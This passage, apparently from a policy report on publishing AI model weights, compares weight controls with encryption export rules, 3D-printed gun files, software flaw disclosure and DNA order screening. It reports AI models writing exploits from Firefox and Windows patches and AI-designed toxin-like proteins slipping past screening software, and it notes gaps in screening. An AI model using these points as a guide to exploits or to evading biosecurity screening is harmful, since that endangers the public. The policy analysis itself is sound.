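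The study does expose a weakness in the controls on physical materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but its routine declarations and inspections depend on lists of named chemicals, which don't include new molecules. A state with good chemists could gain more from avoiding the lists than from the extra toxicity. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that AI brings novices closer to a chemical weapon, and somewhat better evidence that regulators should not rely on lists alone.

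### Encryption code under export rules

Governments have tried to control dangerous files before. Until 1996 the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition, so sending it abroad required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued.

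A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was speech protected by the First Amendment. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in May 1999 and held that the government's licensing rules for encryption source code unlawfully restrained that speech. The court then withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 and let people publish encryption source code online if they notified the government. The case ended without a final ruling on either question.

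Supporters of open weights claim too much when they cite Bernstein as a precedent. The panel's reasoning depended partly on programmers using source code to exchange ideas. People don't read a model's 2.8 trillion weights for ideas, so a court could treat weights differently from source code.

As a way of keeping strong encryption from foreigners, the control failed. Philip Zimmermann's encryption program PGP, released in 1991, soon reached other countries over the internet. Supporters later exported a new version legally by printing its source code in books, which people in Europe scanned back into a computer. The rules did affect companies, which had offices and export sales to lose. For years, American firms sold foreign customers products with 40-bit keys. At the speed of the machine that EFF built to break DES in 1998, trying every 40-bit key would take

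$$\frac{2^{40}}{8.8 \times 10^{10}} \approx 12.5\ \text{seconds}.$$

The export control weakened encryption in ordinary commercial products, which helped American intelligence agencies, but it didn't stop a determined person from using something better. It also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak "export" keys that engineers had never removed.

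US policy on model weights has been similar. The Biden administration's export rule for weights covered only closed models, and limits on public ones would be easy to evade, according to an article in Just Security. The order that cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was the first US export control on an AI model rather than on chips, according to Lawfare. The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download.

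### Files for printed guns

In May 2013 the American group Defense Distributed published files for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol that people could 3D-print. People downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days. The State Department then ordered the group to take them down, using the same export rules that had once covered encryption, but other sites already had copies.

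The government settled with the group in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states sued and a federal judge blocked the plan. Since 2020 the Commerce Department has required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. Designers have continued to publish designs for better weapons, often anonymously, and police in several countries have seized guns made from these files.

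Controlling the file worked no better for guns than it had for encryption. It kept the designs off some respectable websites and hindered the one organisation that published under its own name. But while a person with encryption code has encryption, a person with a gun file still needs a printer, ammunition and some practical skill, and early designs often broke. Governments can regulate several of those requirements. A 2022 US rule, which the Supreme Court upheld in March 2025, treats many kits of gun parts as firearms, so sellers have to add serial numbers and run background checks on buyers.

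How much a file for printing a gun adds to someone's ability to get one depends on where they live. In much of the United States, it is easier to buy a gun than to print one. In Japan, where guns are rare, a printed gun could matter more, and in 2014 a court there sent a man to prison for making them. But the man who killed former prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 used a homemade gun that was not 3D-printed. The file's marginal risk can therefore be low where guns are easy to buy, and also where a determined person can make one without it.

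### Flaws that can be patched

Many arguments for publishing weights come from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws after giving the manufacturer time to fix them. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether this practice suits AI. They wrote after the debate over GPT-2, when several developers had justified full release by comparing language models to software flaws.

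Shevlane and Dafoe weigh how much a publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the knowledge anyway or can't apply it. Those who gain most can use the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it themselves. When model weights are published, this group includes people who couldn't have paid to train the model. Defenders gain only if a remedy is possible, somebody will work on it, and people can adopt it cheaply.

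Published knowledge helps defenders more in software than in other fields. A programmer can often write a repair within weeks that removes a flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of machines. In 2003, by contrast, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. A virus may have no vaccine. The design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a bomb, but it doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter.

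Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI misuse exploits social habits, which makes the flaws involved more like those in locks than those in software. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no software update can fix. Detection tools may help, but attackers can train their systems to evade them, and screening every call would be costly and intrusive. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not judge whether to publish overall, because they left out the other benefits of openness.

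They also rejected the excuse that somebody else will publish soon. They wrote that researchers should ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" That question is a good one for anyone writing a common rule, but it is less useful to a single developer whose rivals have already chosen differently.

Their argument still holds up well for biology but is now too optimistic about software. A published patch also shows where the flaw was, and models are now good at working backwards from it to an exploit. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches, and complete attacks from 8 of 21 patches to the core of Windows. Few people could use that model, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 report in which the downloadable GLM-5.3 did similar work on Firefox patches that were public but had not yet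 reached users. It produced exploits for six releases of the browser at roughly $1,000 each.

Defenders are meanwhile publishing far more flaws. Notable organisations disclosed around 1,550 of high or critical severity in June 2026, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview, according to Epoch AI (2026). Repairing a flaw permanently protects people who install the update from it, but disclosing the flaw may put everyone else in danger. A developer who relies on Shevlane and Dafoe's contrast therefore has to show that the people at risk install updates quickly.

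### Screening orders for DNA

When a harmful use of a model requires physical materials, a government can control those materials instead of the model file. DNA is the most important example, because researchers who want a particular genetic sequence usually order it from a company. The company can screen the order by comparing it with sequences from dangerous organisms and checking who the customer is. RAND lists this screening as one of four layers of defence against a biological attack, alongside limits on information, early detection, and rapid response and attribution. Guerra warns that no single layer can stop every threat.

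Much of the industry screens voluntarily. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, a trade body founded in 2009, say that they represent about 80% of the world's commercial capacity. That doesn't mean that screening stops 80% of attackers, since someone whom one company refuses can try another. If ten companies each had an independent 90% chance of refusing a dangerous order, the chance that all ten would refuse it is

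$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35.$$

Companies that report suspicious orders to each other or to the police can do much better than this, because a refusal then makes the buyer's next attempt riskier.

Actual screening has performed worse than 90%. In a test coordinated with the FBI, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. The orders were legal and nobody assembled a virus, but the test shows that a determined customer could get past most suppliers in 2023. A developer therefore could not have assumed that screening would work.

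AI can weaken the screening of DNA orders by designing proteins that work like a known toxin but have a different sequence. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported that screening software had missed many such designs. Before publishing, the team told the software's makers and helped them write an update, which caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. This is one biological defence that people can patch much as they patch software, but the update works only at suppliers that screen orders and install it.

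The law also has gaps. A 2024 US framework would have required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screen, but it didn't cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and the deadline passed without a replacement. Laboratories can also make DNA themselves on benchtop machines, and no one screens it unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine. Nor can screening catch someone who never places an order, such as a scientist with access to a pathogen in a laboratory freezer.
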